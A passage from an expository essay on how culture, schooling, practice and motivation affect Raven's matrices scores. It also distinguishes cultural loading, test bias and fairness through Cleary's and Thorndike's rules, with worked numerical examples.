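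In 1956 the psychologist Gustav Jahoda reported that teenagers in Ghana had trouble understanding what the task was. At first most held on to a single block, and many stacked the blocks into towers. In Uganda, student nurses and technical students handled verbal tests much as English students did, but they were slow with the blocks and often turned the pattern round or upside down. They spent some time exploring the blocks before building.

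When copying designs, Waodani adults in Ecuador chose colours apparently at random, rotated the designs and made lopsided patterns symmetrical. They often said that their version was "the same" as the model, which suggests that they did not think colour or orientation had to be copied. In all these studies, the researchers attributed the poor results to inexperience with this kind of material rather than an innate difficulty with visual reasoning.

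Familiarity can also raise scores. In a study from New Zealand, the average Māori man scored almost one standard deviation above Western controls on block design, a gap of nearly 15 points on an IQ scale. Gonthier attributes this to experience with *tukutuku*, patterned lattice panels that resemble the block designs. The explanation is plausible, but it came after the result, and the comparison alone cannot show that experience with the panels raised the scores.

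Experiments by Robert Serpell in the 1970s provide better evidence, because they varied the material. Zambian children who often made wire models copied patterns much better in wire than in drawings. They also did substantially better in wire than English children, who had far less practice with it. A general weakness in spatial ability cannot explain why the same children do well in one material and badly in another.

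Unlike the tasks discussed above, a matrix does not require the test-taker to make anything. Jahoda also gave the Ghanaian teenagers Raven's matrices, and they scored fairly close to an English sample after a long introduction to the test. The matrices caused them much less trouble than the blocks, so their problems with blocks are a poor guide to the size of culture's effect on matrix scores. But the teenagers needed the long introduction, which an ordinary testing session does not provide.

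### How much the conventions matter

Gonthier concedes that nobody has measured how much each of these influences contributes to scores. The review shows that culture could affect every step, but not whether removing all these effects would raise a group's average by one item or by ten. Health, nutrition and the quality of schools also differ between the groups, and they could lower scores by impairing reasoning itself.

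The most striking cases are the least representative. When researchers showed pictures on paper to Me'en people in Ethiopia who had never handled paper, some sniffed it, crumpled it and chewed the corners. They recognised pictures printed on coarse cloth, and gradually learned to recognise those on paper. Unfamiliarity with paper cannot explain the low scores of the Indian government-school pupils, who had used it for years.

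Some clinicians who test across cultures also think well of matrices. Dingwall, Pinkerton and Lindeman (2013), in *People like numbers*, interviewed 22 clinicians who assessed Aboriginal people in Australia's Northern Territory. Many of the psychologists, one of them Aboriginal, said their clients completed matrices well and enjoyed them. One called Raven's test "probably relatively culturally unbiased" and would choose it first. Another used a short test that includes matrices, but thought its scores almost certainly underestimated people's ability.

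These are impressions from practice, and the clinicians were mostly comparing matrices with tests that depend heavily on English and schooling. One psychologist said that clients scored 10 to 15 points lower on the main Wechsler test, a widely used set of verbal and practical tasks, than on a matrix test they took afterwards. The order may have raised the matrix scores, since the clients had by then had some practice at being tested. Even at face value, the gap would show only that matrices are less culturally loaded than the Wechsler test.

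Whether a verbal or a nonverbal test is less culturally loaded depends on who is taking it. A verbal test in a language someone knows well is very different from one in a language they barely speak, so the clinicians' view need not contradict the results from Uganda, where students did better on verbal tests than on blocks. Gonthier also points out that testers can translate words, but a grid of figures keeps the conventions of the people who designed it.

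Gonthier argues that familiarity is a matter of degree, in reply to the objection that most test takers know paper and triangles. A child who reads little may scan from left to right less automatically, and a child with less schooling may find it harder to keep abstract shapes in mind, even if both know what a triangle is. Studies within a single country have found that people who cannot read do worse than readers on visual tests, and that the gap is sometimes larger than on verbal tests. Gonthier still expects the effects to be smaller between groups that share a country and a language, and notes that black children in the United States have read comic books too.

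The reply gives a reason to look for effects among ordinary schoolchildren, but it does not show that they are large. An influence that varies by degree can still become negligible after a few years of school. People who cannot read have also missed everything else school teaches, so their results do not isolate the effect of knowing the conventions.

Gonthier lists several ways to test how people perceive and remember the figures. Researchers could ask people to name every shape in a cell, test their memory for abstract figures, or have them judge whether two figures are the same. These tasks would be especially useful because they require no rule-finding, and someone who cannot see a difference on which an item depends fails before reasoning about any rule.

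Gonthier also predicts that eye-tracking will show less orderly exploration among non-Western readers. That result would be harder to interpret, because people who explore a matrix less systematically tend to score lower anyway. A disorderly gaze could come from unfamiliarity with grids or from not knowing how to solve the item.

Mirrored items would allow a sharper test of whether reading direction affects scores. Readers of English and readers of Arabic could each solve some items in the usual layout and others in mirror image. If reading habits matter, each group should do better in the layout that matches its own reading direction. A difference in general reasoning would instead lower one group's scores in both layouts. The size of each group's advantage in its own direction would show how many more items people solve when the layout suits their reading habits, a figure the debate still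 lacks.

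## What schooling, practice and motivation do to a score

A person's score on the matrices can rise because they reason better, have learned how such tests work, or try harder. Comparing people who went to school with people who didn't cannot separate these causes, partly because more able children tend to stay in school longer. The most useful studies compare people whose schooling, practice or circumstances differ by chance or because a researcher assigned them to different conditions.

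### A year of school

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined studies of 615,812 people in total, each of which used one of three comparisons to avoid this problem. The last two columns give the IQ points associated with one extra year of school.

| Who the researchers compared | People | All tests | Fluid tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with the same test score when young but different amounts of schooling | 51,645 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
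| People who left school before and after a law lengthened compulsory schooling | 456,963 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Children of similar age whom a birthday cutoff placed in different grades | 107,204 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

The fluid tests covered memory and processing speed as well as reasoning, so the last column is only a rough guide to the matrices.

The birthday cutoffs give the largest estimate, but the children were only about ten when they took the tests, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that followed such children into adulthood. The method also assumes that scores would have kept rising with age at the same rate on the other side of the cutoff, which is hard to check. Many of the tests covered reading, arithmetic or science, which schools teach directly. On the other tests, a year of school added 3.8 points.

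Comparing adults who had the same early score has a different weakness, because any single score depends partly on luck. Of two children who both score 110 at the age of eleven, the one who later goes to university is more likely to have scored below their usual level that day. If that person scores higher at fifty, some of the difference may already have existed at eleven. In *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, a response to the meta-analysis, the estimated benefit of higher education is smaller once the model allows for such errors.

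Changes in the law avoid this problem, because pupils had no say in when the law changed. In the best-known case, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. Municipalities made the change in different years, so boys of the same age came under the old rules in some places and the new rules in others. *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores* (Brinch and Galloway, 2012) uses scores from a test that the military gave to nearly all men at about 19, with a sample of 107,223 men born between 1950 and 1958. It compares the change in average scores in municipalities that had just introduced the reform with the change elsewhere over the same years.

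The reform raised the average IQ by 0.60 points. It raised average schooling by only 0.163 of a year, because most boys were already staying longer than the law required. Dividing one figure by the other gives the effect of a full year:

0.603 ÷ 0.163 ≈ 3.7 IQ points

As a check, Brinch and Galloway repeated the analysis as if the reform had come two years earlier or later than it did, and found no clear effect in either case.

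The figure of 3.7 is less certain than the 0.60. The division assumes that the reform affected scores only by lengthening school, but it also gave all pupils a more academic curriculum. If the curriculum produced part of the gain, the effect of an extra year alone is smaller. The estimate also falls to 2.4 when the analysis includes the last boys before the reform, many of whom had already had some of the new schooling. The military tested only men, and its test combined arithmetic, word similarities and figure problems modelled on Raven's. Brinch and Galloway analysed only the combined score, so it is unclear whether the figure problems contributed to the gain.

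The Swedish military assigned test dates almost at random, so some young men had spent more days in school than others when they took the test. Carlsson, Dahl and Rooth (2012), in *The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills*, found that ten extra school days raised scores on synonyms and technical comprehension by about 1 percent of a standard deviation. At that rate, a 180-day school year would add 2.7 IQ points. Scores on the logic and spatial tests, which are closer to Raven's matrices, did not rise with extra school days, though they rose modestly with age.

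The Swedish result conflicts with the gain of 2.3 points on fluid tests after changes in the law. Both could be right if school improves reasoning mainly at younger ages, or if the gain comes from being at school instead of at work. The Swedish men were near the end of secondary school, and the study compared them over days or weeks. Still, the conflict makes it hard to be confident about how much schooling raises scores on reasoning tests.

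Multiplying these estimates by twelve does not give the effect of a whole school career. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains add up from one year to the next, and they expected later years to add less. But the gains from changes in the law seem to last. People in those studies were 48 on average when they took the tests, and the effect was no smaller among the oldest.

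### Where schooling is recent or uneven

In countries where nearly every child goes to school, a child's age almost determines their grade. That is much less true in rural Malawi, where children start late, repeat years or drop out. Van de Vijver and Brouwers (2009), in *Schooling and basic aspects of intelligence*, gave 12 items from the Coloured version to 268 children there, aged 7 to 14. Children got 0.27 more answers right for each extra year of age and 0.16 more for each extra year of school, but neither age nor schooling made a difference when the other was held constant. Van de Vijver and Brouwers concluded that basic reasoning develops in much the same way with or without school.

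The scores are a weak basis for that conclusion. The 14 eight-year-olds averaged 6.2 correct and the 22 twelve-year-olds 4.3, when guessing alone would give 2. A test that barely detects four years of development is unlikely to detect the effect of a year of school. Only 20 of the children had never been to school, and the schools were very poor, in a country with about 120 pupils per classroom and one textbook for every four pupils. The result may therefore mean only that attending an overcrowded school does little for matrix scores. That would be consistent with the 45-country meta-analysis, which linked scores to the strength of a country's education system.

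*The cultural construction of "executive function"* (Kroupin, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found much larger differences in a study of children who had never been to school, although its tests did not include matrices. It studied executive function, the ability to control one's attention and actions, for example by keeping information in mind or switching to a new rule. This ability is relevant to the matrices because Carpenter and colleagues traced much of the difference between good and average solvers to how many goals they could manage at once.

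In one task, children from Britain, Bolivia and the Kunene region, on the border of Namibia and Angola, had to sort cards by colour and then by shape. Nearly all the British children over five could switch rules. In Kunene, 7 of the 20 unschooled children over ten kept sorting by the first rule, compared with 1 of 41 schooled children of the same age. Most children without good schooling also failed to repeat even two words in reverse order, despite several explanations and examples.

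The comparison within Kunene is more informative, since both groups came from closely related communities. But the children were not assigned to school at random. Parents who send a child to school may differ from those who don't, and Kroupin and colleagues accept that their data do not confirm schooling as the cause. *School changes minds* (2026) gives a better estimate of the effect of one year of school. It combines 12 studies that compared children between 4 and 9 with others of the same age in a lower grade. The extra year raised executive function by 0.24 of a standard deviation, equivalent to 3.6 points on an IQ scale.

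Kroupin and colleagues argue that school teaches a real skill, handling arbitrary rules and information without context, and that tests of executive function partly measure this skill. They reject the idea that the unschooled children were merely unfamiliar with testing, since on most tasks at least 90 percent of every group passed a check that they had understood the instructions. They also argue that because ten-year-olds in Kunene herd livestock and look after younger children, their card sorting results cannot mean that they have less self-control than a British five-year-old.

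Mazzaferro, Obradovic and colleagues (2026) responded to the study in *The case for contextually grounded executive function measurement*. Bownds (2026), summarising the exchange on a science blog, writes that researchers can keep the idea of executive function but need to rethink how and where they measure it. Researchers face the same choice with matrices. A child who has never had to follow an arbitrary rule on paper may use similar reasoning every day on problems that no test includes.

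### Rising scores across generations

Schooling spread during the twentieth century, and scores rose with it. The political scientist James Flynn documented the rise, now called the Flynn effect, in *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987). His best evidence came from the Netherlands, where the military gave 40 items from Raven's test to nearly all 18-year-old men. In 1952, 31 percent of them got more than 24 items right, and by the early 1980s, 82 percent did.

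If the scores follow a normal curve, the average man in 1952 scored about 0.49 standard deviations below that mark, and the average man thirty years later scored 0.92 above it. The difference of 1.41 standard deviations equals 21 IQ points. Nearly every young man took the test, so a change in who took it cannot explain the rise.

The Dutch gain was unusually large. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost four million people. Scores on fluid tests rose by an average of 0.41 points a year between 1924 and 2013, about twice as fast as scores on tests of knowledge. The gain on fluid tests fell from 0.93 points a year in the late 1920s and early 1930s to 0.20 around the Second World War, then recovered to 0.43 before falling to 0.22 after 1985. The samples varied widely, and 83 were of patients with conditions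 such as learning disabilities, so the exact figures matter less than the general pattern.

By then the rise had stopped in Norway and Sweden, and scores in Denmark and Finland had begun to fall. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a newer meta-analysis from Vienna, covers the years up to 2025 and finds changes ranging from a loss of 0.11 points a year to a gain of 0.30, depending on the ability. According to the paper, tests may not measure the same thing in different generations, which limits what anyone can conclude from the trends.

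Using Norwegian military records, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, found that both the rise and the later fall in scores appeared among brothers from the same families. A change in which families had the most children could not produce that pattern, so something in the brothers' surroundings must have changed, though the records do not show what.

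Schooling probably explains part of the rise. Brinch and Galloway estimated Norway's total gain at about 1.6 points for men born between 1950 and 1958, and attributed over a third of it to the school reform. That share may be too high, because about a quarter of the men in their sample lived in municipalities where the reform came too early or too late to affect the trend between those birth years. Accounting for these men reduces the share to a little under 30 percent.

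Education cannot fully explain the rise in scores. Pietschnig and Voracek point out that longer schooling should raise knowledge more than reasoning, but reasoning rose more, and that scores also rose among children too young for school. Other explanations also fall short. Marriage between people from more distant populations might have raised scores, but by at most about 3 points in fifty years, according to one estimate. People may also have become more willing to guess, but studies that allowed for this still found substantial gains.

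Fox and Mitchum's knowledge-based theory, published in 2013, is more specific about how people's thinking changed. They proposed that people born later had learned to look for abstract relations between figures. In an easy matrix item, the solver can match figures that look alike, but a harder one requires matching figures that look nothing alike and play the same part in a pattern, as the ring, cross and star do in the earlier example. If so, the gap between generations should depend on how abstract a match each item requires, not just on how difficult the item is.

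Fox and Mitchum tested this theory with old records of answers to individual items. As they had predicted, people born around 1940 were less able to make the most abstract matches than people born around 1990. This supports the theory better than a general link between modern life and higher scores would, because their predictions about particular items could have been wrong. But they had not chosen the samples, and the answers cannot show where the younger people learned the skill. School, computers and office work are all obvious candidates.

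### Practice and familiar material

People can also raise their scores just by taking the test again. *Retesting in Selection Settings* (Hausknecht et al., 2007) combined results from more than 130,000 people who took a test of mental ability at least twice. The average gain was about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 4 IQ points, and it was larger when people had coaching or took the identical test.

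Scores rose more among the 629 Indian government-school pupils who took the Coloured version twice. Their average went from 18.45 correct to 21.40 in about a year, a gain of nearly 3 items. Some of this came from growing older, but Vogelzang and colleagues found that each year of age went with only 0.56 more correct answers across the whole sample. That would leave about 2.4 items for other causes, or roughly 6 IQ points given the group's standard deviation of about 6 items.

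But 0.56 may be too low an estimate of a year's growth. The sample included only children in years 4 and 5, so many of the older ones had presumably started late or repeated a year. The children also had another year of school between the two tests, which the research above suggests could raise scores by several points. The size of the practice effect is unknown because the study had no comparison group of children of the same age and grade who took the test for the first time on the later date.

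The gain would still affect how a teacher reads a result. Under the new norms for government schools, a nine-year-old with 18 correct answers has an IQ of 100. A year later, the same child with 21 correct answers has an IQ of 105, even though the norms allow for age. A child who missed the first test would not have this advantage.

Scores can depend on experience with the material as well as experience with the test. In Serpell's experiments, Zambian children copied patterns better than English children in wire, while English children did better with pencil and paper. The two groups did about equally well in clay, which both knew. Each group therefore did better in the medium it had more experience with. Serpell did not assign the children to years of wire modelling or drawing, so other differences between the groups could have contributed, but it is hard to think of one that would favour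 the Zambian children in wire, the English children in drawing and neither group in clay.

Malda, Van de Vijver and Temane (2010) applied the same idea to mental tests in *Rugby versus soccer in South Africa*. They wrote two versions of tests of memory, attention and reasoning, one with content familiar to white Afrikaans-speaking children and one with content familiar to black Tswana-speaking children. Both versions required the same mental steps. Children generally did better on the version made for their own group, most clearly on the tests of working memory and of reasoning with figures.

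This is direct evidence that content can change the gap between two groups on a reasoning test. It is less clear how much of the gap on Raven's matrices has the same cause, since those items use plain shapes instead of scenes or objects from one group's daily life. Two versions of a test may also differ in difficulty for reasons other than culture. Comparing how much each group gains from its own version only partly avoids that problem.

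### Effort, stereotypes and money worries

A test taker who doesn't try will score below their ability. *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth and colleagues, 2011) combined experiments on about 2,000 people in which researchers offered only some of them a reward for doing well. Rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 of a standard deviation, nearly 10 IQ points, with larger gains among people who had scored below average to begin with.

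That figure is probably too high. Some of the largest effects came from studies by Stephen Breuning, a psychologist who pleaded guilty in 1988 to submitting false research data to a US government agency. Later experiments have found much smaller effects. Bates and Gignac (2022) paid adults for good results and found that effort had only a minor effect on IQ scores. But these adults had volunteered, so they were presumably already trying. A bored teenager whose school requires the test may have more room to try harder.

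Stereotype threat, in which people do worse because they fear confirming a low opinion of their group, may also affect scores. Brown and Day (2006), in *The Difference Isn't Black and White*, gave the Advanced version of Raven's test to black and white American students. Black students scored lower than white students when the instructions were the usual ones or described the items as an IQ test, but the two groups scored about the same when the instructions described the items as a set of puzzles.

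That result comes from a small sample at one university, so it does not show that a change in wording would generally remove a gap that people have argued about for decades. Research on stereotype threat also has a poor record in larger tests. *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores* (Flore, Mulder and Wicherts, 2018), a preregistered study of over 2,000 Dutch secondary school students, found that reminding girls of the stereotype about women and mathematics made no difference to their scores. That experiment concerned gender and mathematics, so it does not directly refute the result on Raven's test, but it makes a small, striking finding of this type much less persuasive until someone repeats it on a larger scale.

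Poverty may also affect scores from one month to the next. Mani and colleagues (2013), in *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, tested 464 sugarcane farmers in southern India before the harvest, when money was short, and again after it. On a short set of Raven's items, the farmers averaged 4.35 correct before the harvest and 5.45 after. The same farmers took the test both times, so differences between farmers in schooling or lasting ability cannot explain the change.

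To check whether practice explained the farmers' higher scores after the harvest, Mani and colleagues kept back a group of about 100 farmers who took the test only then. These farmers did about as well as those taking it for the second time. But the harvest changes more than income. Farmers may also eat, sleep and work differently before and after it.

Much of the criticism concerns a companion experiment, in which American shoppers thought about an expensive or a cheap car repair before taking the tests. The original analysis divided the shoppers into rich and poor. Wicherts and Scholten (2013) reanalysed the data using the shoppers' actual incomes and could not confirm that money worries harmed the poor in particular. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, tested low-income Americans shortly before or after payday and found no difference in mental performance.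 Payday is a smaller event than a harvest that brings in most of a year's income, so the farmers' result may still be right, but it needs repeating with farmers.

### Reasoning in general or skill at the test

If people get better at general reasoning, they should also do better on problems that look nothing like the ones they practised. By that standard, practice and familiarity mostly improve skill at the test. The Zambian children's experience with wire did not make them better than the English children at drawing the same patterns, and no one thinks an hour with a test booklet makes a person better at reasoning about other things.

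Rewards and reassuring instructions cannot teach anyone to reason in the few minutes before a test, so when they raise scores, they do so by letting people show more of an ability they already have. Mani and colleagues argue that poverty temporarily worsens reasoning itself, because money worries take up attention. A farmer short of cash would then also reason less well about everyday decisions. The payday study gives some reason to doubt their claim.

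The rise across generations is harder to classify. Flynn doubted in 1987 that it was a rise in intelligence, because a gain as large as the Dutch one should have produced many more geniuses, and nobody had noticed such an increase. Others have pointed to signs of real improvement, such as younger top chess players and growing numbers of patents and scientific papers, though these could also reflect more chess training and more scientists. Fox and Mitchum's account falls between the two positions. Looking for abstract relations is useful beyond the matrices, for example in algebra or programming, but it is one learned skill, and people could improve at it without getting better at every kind of reasoning.

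Schooling has the best evidence of a broad effect, since it raises scores on many kinds of test. But it could do this by improving many separate skills, without increasing *g*. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell whether *g* had risen, because most of the studies they used reported individual tests. An earlier paper by Ritchie and two colleagues, *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (2015), tested this directly in 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten different tests at about 70. The model that best fitted the data had education improving particular skills directly, without raising *g*. However, the study used childhood scores to adjust for earlier ability, which has the weakness already described.

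Researchers also disagree about how school might raise reasoning scores. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that pupils may learn better strategies and test-taking skills, or that years of mental stimulation may change the brain. Only the change in the brain would clearly be a gain in reasoning itself, though a good strategy can also help outside the test.

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that had tested whether IQ points gained through schooling themselves improve people's work or health. They cite a study in which raising the school-leaving age improved both IQ and several measures of health, but longer schooling could have improved health in other ways, such as by leading to better-paid jobs.

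## Cultural loading, bias and fairness told apart

If schooling raises scores, groups with less of it will tend to score lower. People may then call the test culturally loaded, biased or unfair. These are different faults, though people may treat the words as synonyms, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

Cultural loading is how much scores depend on what people learn from their culture. Test bias is a systematic error that makes scores mean or predict different things in different groups. Fairness is a judgment about whether a particular use of the scores is just.

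Each can occur alone. A test on a country's road signs is heavily loaded, because newcomers have seen fewer of them. But it may measure everyone's knowledge of the signs equally well, and few people would object to its use for driving licences. Now suppose that a faulty timer gives the pupils in one region five minutes less than everyone else for a matrix test. Their scores underestimate their reasoning, which is bias, but culture has nothing to do with it. If the researchers only wanted an average and made no decisions about the pupils, they have not used the scores unfairly either. Finally, a school might measure children's eyesight perfectly and then seat those who see badly at the back. That is unfair, although the eye test is neither loaded nor biased. (A machine has no claim to just treatment, so fair use does not arise when a machine takes the test.)

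### Why a gap in averages does not prove bias

The best-known defence of mental tests against the charge of bias is *Bias in Mental Testing* (1980), by the American educational psychologist Arthur Jensen. In 1969 he had suggested that genes as well as environment might contribute to the gap of about one standard deviation between the average IQs of black and white Americans. As Jensen recalled in 1987, critics often replied that cultural bias in the tests had created the gap. In the book, he concluded that the tests were generally not biased against native-born, English-speaking minorities in the United States. That conclusion does not cover immigrants who take a test in a second language, or comparisons between countries.

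Jensen called the assumption that an unbiased test must give every group the same average the "egalitarian fallacy". If two groups differ in what a test measures, an accurate test will show the difference, whatever caused it. For example, an accurate tape measure shows that badly nourished children are shorter than well-fed ones. Similarly, if good schools improve reasoning, an unbiased matrix test would show a gap between children from good and bad schools. Equal averages do not prove that a test is unbiased either, since an error against one group could hide that group's real advantage.

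The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould reviewed Jensen's book in *Jensen Then and Now* (The New York Review of Books, 1980). He accepted that the tests were unbiased in the statistical sense, meaning that a given score predicts the same results for every group. But he argued that people who call IQ tests biased usually mean that low scores reflect poor schooling or upbringing instead of inborn ability, and that Jensen's evidence did not address this charge. Gould noted that Jensen separated bias from fairness and called cultural loading a subjective judgment, but used "bias" in the everyday sense elsewhere in the book.

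The two arguments are compatible, because an unbiased test can still produce a gap that is not inborn.

### Where bias can enter a matrix test

Fons van de Vijver, a cross-cultural psychologist who worked on the 45-country comparison of Raven's scores, divided bias into construct, method and item bias.

Construct bias means that a test measures a different ability, or a different mix of abilities, in different groups. A matrix test would have this bias if scores depended mostly on reasoning in one group and mostly on experience with diagrams in another. Some results from Africa show signs of it. Gonthier cites a review in which scores on Raven's matrices were less closely related to *g*, and to other tests of the same ability, in African samples than in Western ones. A single ability also did not fully account for the pattern of answers. Construct bias would produce these results, but so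 could careless testing or items that were too hard for most of the sample.

Method bias comes from the medium, the instructions or the testing situation, and it can affect every item. Without their long introduction to the matrices, for example, the Ghanaian teenagers might have done worse throughout the test. Time limits can have a similar effect. One experienced psychologist told Dingwall and colleagues that Aboriginal clients "don't really get into being timed". The test taker's relationship with the tester also matters. Gonthier quotes a study whose researchers relied on Africans' supposed "awe and reverence" for white men to get at least half-hearted cooperation, which is hardly enough for a difficult reasoning test.

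Item bias affects particular questions. If recognising the fleur-de-lys helps French pupils with one item of the Coloured version, that item is easier for them than for equally able children elsewhere, even if the other 35 are unbiased. Psychologists look for such items using differential item functioning methods.

A test maker can fix item bias by replacing the biased items. Method bias is harder to find, because comparing items won't reveal it if the testing situation has made them all harder by the same amount. Construct bias is the most serious of the three for comparing groups, since no adjustment to the total scores will make them measure the same ability in each group.

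### Cleary's rule for prediction

Many test users care more about what a score predicts than about what it measures. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination by larger employers and universities that received federal money, and the public soon asked whether their tests discriminated. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the first quantitative measure of test bias to T. Anne Cleary, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service.

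To apply Cleary's rule, a researcher plots each student's test score against a later result, such as college grades, and fits a regression line that gives the average result for each score. If one line fits both groups, a given score predicts the same grades for members of either. The test is biased if predictions from the common line are consistently too high or too low for one group.

In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) applied the rule to black and white students at three American colleges, using the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), a college admission test. At two colleges she found no significant difference between the lines. At the third, the common line predicted higher grades for black students than they earned, so by her definition the SAT was slightly biased in their favour. She published the work in a journal in 1968. Later, larger studies also found that the SAT predicted higher grades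 for black students than they earned.

Cleary's rule cannot show that a test is free of culture. Suppose two groups reason equally well, but one has much less experience with print and diagrams. This lowers the group's average by one standard deviation on a matrix test and by half a standard deviation in school grades, because schoolwork uses print and diagrams too. If each standard deviation on the test goes with half a standard deviation in grades within both groups, the group's lower test average predicts its lower grade average exactly. The same regression line fits both groups, so the test passes Cleary's rule even though the entire gap comes from unfamiliarity.

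Greenfield's argument that schools teach the conventions tests depend on makes such cases plausible. A psychologist in Australia described the same problem to Dingwall and colleagues. Some Aboriginal clients had scores that indicated an intellectual disability they did not have, but the psychologist still expected them to perform at that level in a Western school. The psychologist Janet Helms drew a similar distinction in the title of a 2006 article listed in *The Cambridge Handbook of Intelligence*, "Fairness is not validity or cultural bias in racial-group assessment".

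The result a test predicts may also be biased. If teachers grade one group too harshly, even a perfectly accurate test will predict higher grades than its members receive, and so will seem to favour them. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that the SAT may be biased against black students, but less so than college grades. This would fit the finding that the SAT predicts higher grades for black students than they receive.

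### What the studies of prediction found

After forty years of research following Cleary, psychologists agreed to an unusual degree that the lines for different groups rarely differ in slope, which is how much the predicted result rises with each extra point on the test. They also agreed that where the lines differ in height, the common line usually predicts better results for minority groups than they achieve. Researchers reported the same pattern for job and admission tests in the United States, and for other groups in the Netherlands, Israel and South Africa.

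Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce argued in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* (2010) that both findings could result from the method. Most studies were too small to detect a difference in slope. In 406 studies of job tests that one journal published between 1954 and 1969, the median sample was 68 people. Even studies with large samples could miss a difference. In one study of 17,020 white and 1,212 black workers, test scores correlated with supervisors' ratings at .15 for white workers and .10 for black workers. If that difference was real, the study had only about a 10 percent chance of detecting it.

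Even a difference that small can affect many people, though the size and direction of the harm are uncertain. Aguinis and colleagues calculated that an employer who used the common line to select people like these would have wrongly rejected about 250 of the 1,212 black applicants. In a second comparison from the same study, with 6,296 black workers, the employer would instead have wrongly hired about 1,134 of them.

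Measurement error alone can make one group's regression line higher than the other's. Suppose that each unit of ability adds 0.5 to job performance in both groups, and that the groups differ by one unit of ability on average, so their average performance differs by 0.5. If a fifth of the variation in test scores within each group is due to chance, the line predicting performance from test scores has a slope of only 0.4 in each group. The difference in test scores then accounts for 0.4 of the performance gap, and the remaining 0.1 appears as a difference in height between the lines. A single line fitted to both groups will therefore predict performance that is too high for the lower-scoring group, even though ability and performance are related in the same way in both groups.

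Aguinis and colleagues found that, with realistic values for the test's reliability and the gap between groups, a study of 250 people would show a false difference in height about 12 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. With 1,500 people the figure was 46 percent, because a larger sample makes the same small distortion easier to detect.

These calculations weaken the claim that job tests favour minorities, but they do not show that the tests disadvantage them. Aguinis and colleagues expected slopes to differ for cultural reasons, such as a belief among minorities that high scores will not bring them the same rewards, and because of stereotype threat, which has found little support in larger experiments. Larger studies with better measures of performance are needed to establish whether slopes do differ. Most of the evidence comes from job and admission tests, so it is a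 weak guide to how well Raven's matrices predict outcomes for groups such as the Indian government-school pupils.

### Cultural load and heritability

Psychologists often treat culturally loaded tests as poorer measures of ability than reasoning tests, because scores on loaded tests depend on what people have had the chance to learn. Scientific American's *The Heritability of Intelligence* explains that, on this view, scores on tests of knowledge should also be less heritable. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with differences in their genes.

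Kan, Wicherts and colleagues (2013), in *On the Nature and Nurture of Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities*, found the reverse among adults. They combined 23 twin studies with 7,852 participants, most of whom had taken one of the Wechsler tests. They measured each part's cultural load as the share of its items that test makers had changed when adapting the adult version for 13 countries. That share was 35 percent for vocabulary, 22 percent for general knowledge, 1 percent for block design and zero for repeating strings of digits.

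The more culturally loaded a part was, the more closely it was related to *g*, with correlations of .82 in the children's version and .83 in the adult version. The more loaded parts also tended to be more heritable, with correlations of .40 in adults and .30 in children, though the result in children could be due to chance.

Kan and colleagues think people's genes affect which environments they end up in. A child who learns slightly faster may read more, enter a more demanding class and later take a job that requires more knowledge. Identical twins tend to have similar environments because they share genes. Twin studies then count the effects of those environments as genetic, especially for the knowledge that society rewards. On this account, *g* may simply reflect how school and work develop several abilities together, though the data do not rule out a single underlying ability.

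Psychologists who regard *g* as a real cause have other explanations. Working out the meanings of thousands of words over many years may require more reasoning than any test puzzle, so vocabulary could depend heavily on *g*. Or schooling may be so uniform that it adds little to differences in knowledge, so that genes account for more of them. Kan and colleagues answer that nobody has established how much reasoning it takes to learn vocabulary, and that Western schools differ a great deal. They accept that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

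Their measure of cultural load also misses anything unfamiliar about the task as a whole, because it counts only changes to items. Block design comes out as almost free of culture, although students in Uganda and teenagers in Ghana had great difficulty with the blocks. A matrix test might also get a low figure, because people adapting it for another country rarely redraw the grids.

The finding still matters for the argument about group averages. Some researchers have used the links between score gaps, *g* and heritability to argue that the gaps are genetic. Gonthier replies that the most heritable tests are also the most culturally loaded, so these links cannot be used to separate genetic from cultural causes. Gould had made the more basic objection that heritability describes differences within a group and does not explain why two groups have different averages. Height may be more than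 90 percent heritable in a population whose members are all short because of poor nutrition. This objection holds even if the heritability of adult IQ is as high as 80 percent, a figure that Kan and colleagues quote from earlier research.

### Thorndike's rule and the conflict in numbers

In 1971 the psychologist Robert L. Thorndike shifted the discussion from tests to selection decisions. His rule, which Cole's *Bias in Selection* quotes and compares with others, is that the percentage of applicants accepted from each group should be proportional to the percentage who would succeed. If 50 percent of one group and 80 percent of another would succeed, their acceptance rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80.

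A test that satisfies Cleary's rule can easily break Thorndike's. Take two groups, A and B, and measure both the test and the outcome in standard deviations, with group A's average at zero on each. Group B averages −1 on the test and −0.5 on the outcome. One line fits both groups:

predicted outcome = 0.5 × test score

A college accepts everyone who scores above zero on the test, and anyone whose outcome is above zero counts as a success. If scores and outcomes follow normal curves, the results are:

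| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 50% | 16% |
| Would succeed | 50% | 31% |
| Accepted, among those who would succeed | 67% | 32% |

The test meets Cleary's rule, because a given score predicts the same outcome in both groups, but it fails Thorndike's, because group B makes up a far smaller share of the accepted students than its success rate would justify. The mismatch arises because the test predicts the outcome imperfectly and the groups differ twice as much on the test as on the outcome.

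The college could meet Thorndike's rule by lowering group B's cut-off to −0.5, which would accept 31 percent of that group. But it would then accept a member of group B who scores −0.4 (predicted outcome −0.2) and reject a member of group A who scores −0.1 (predicted outcome −0.05). The rejected applicant could reasonably call that unfair.

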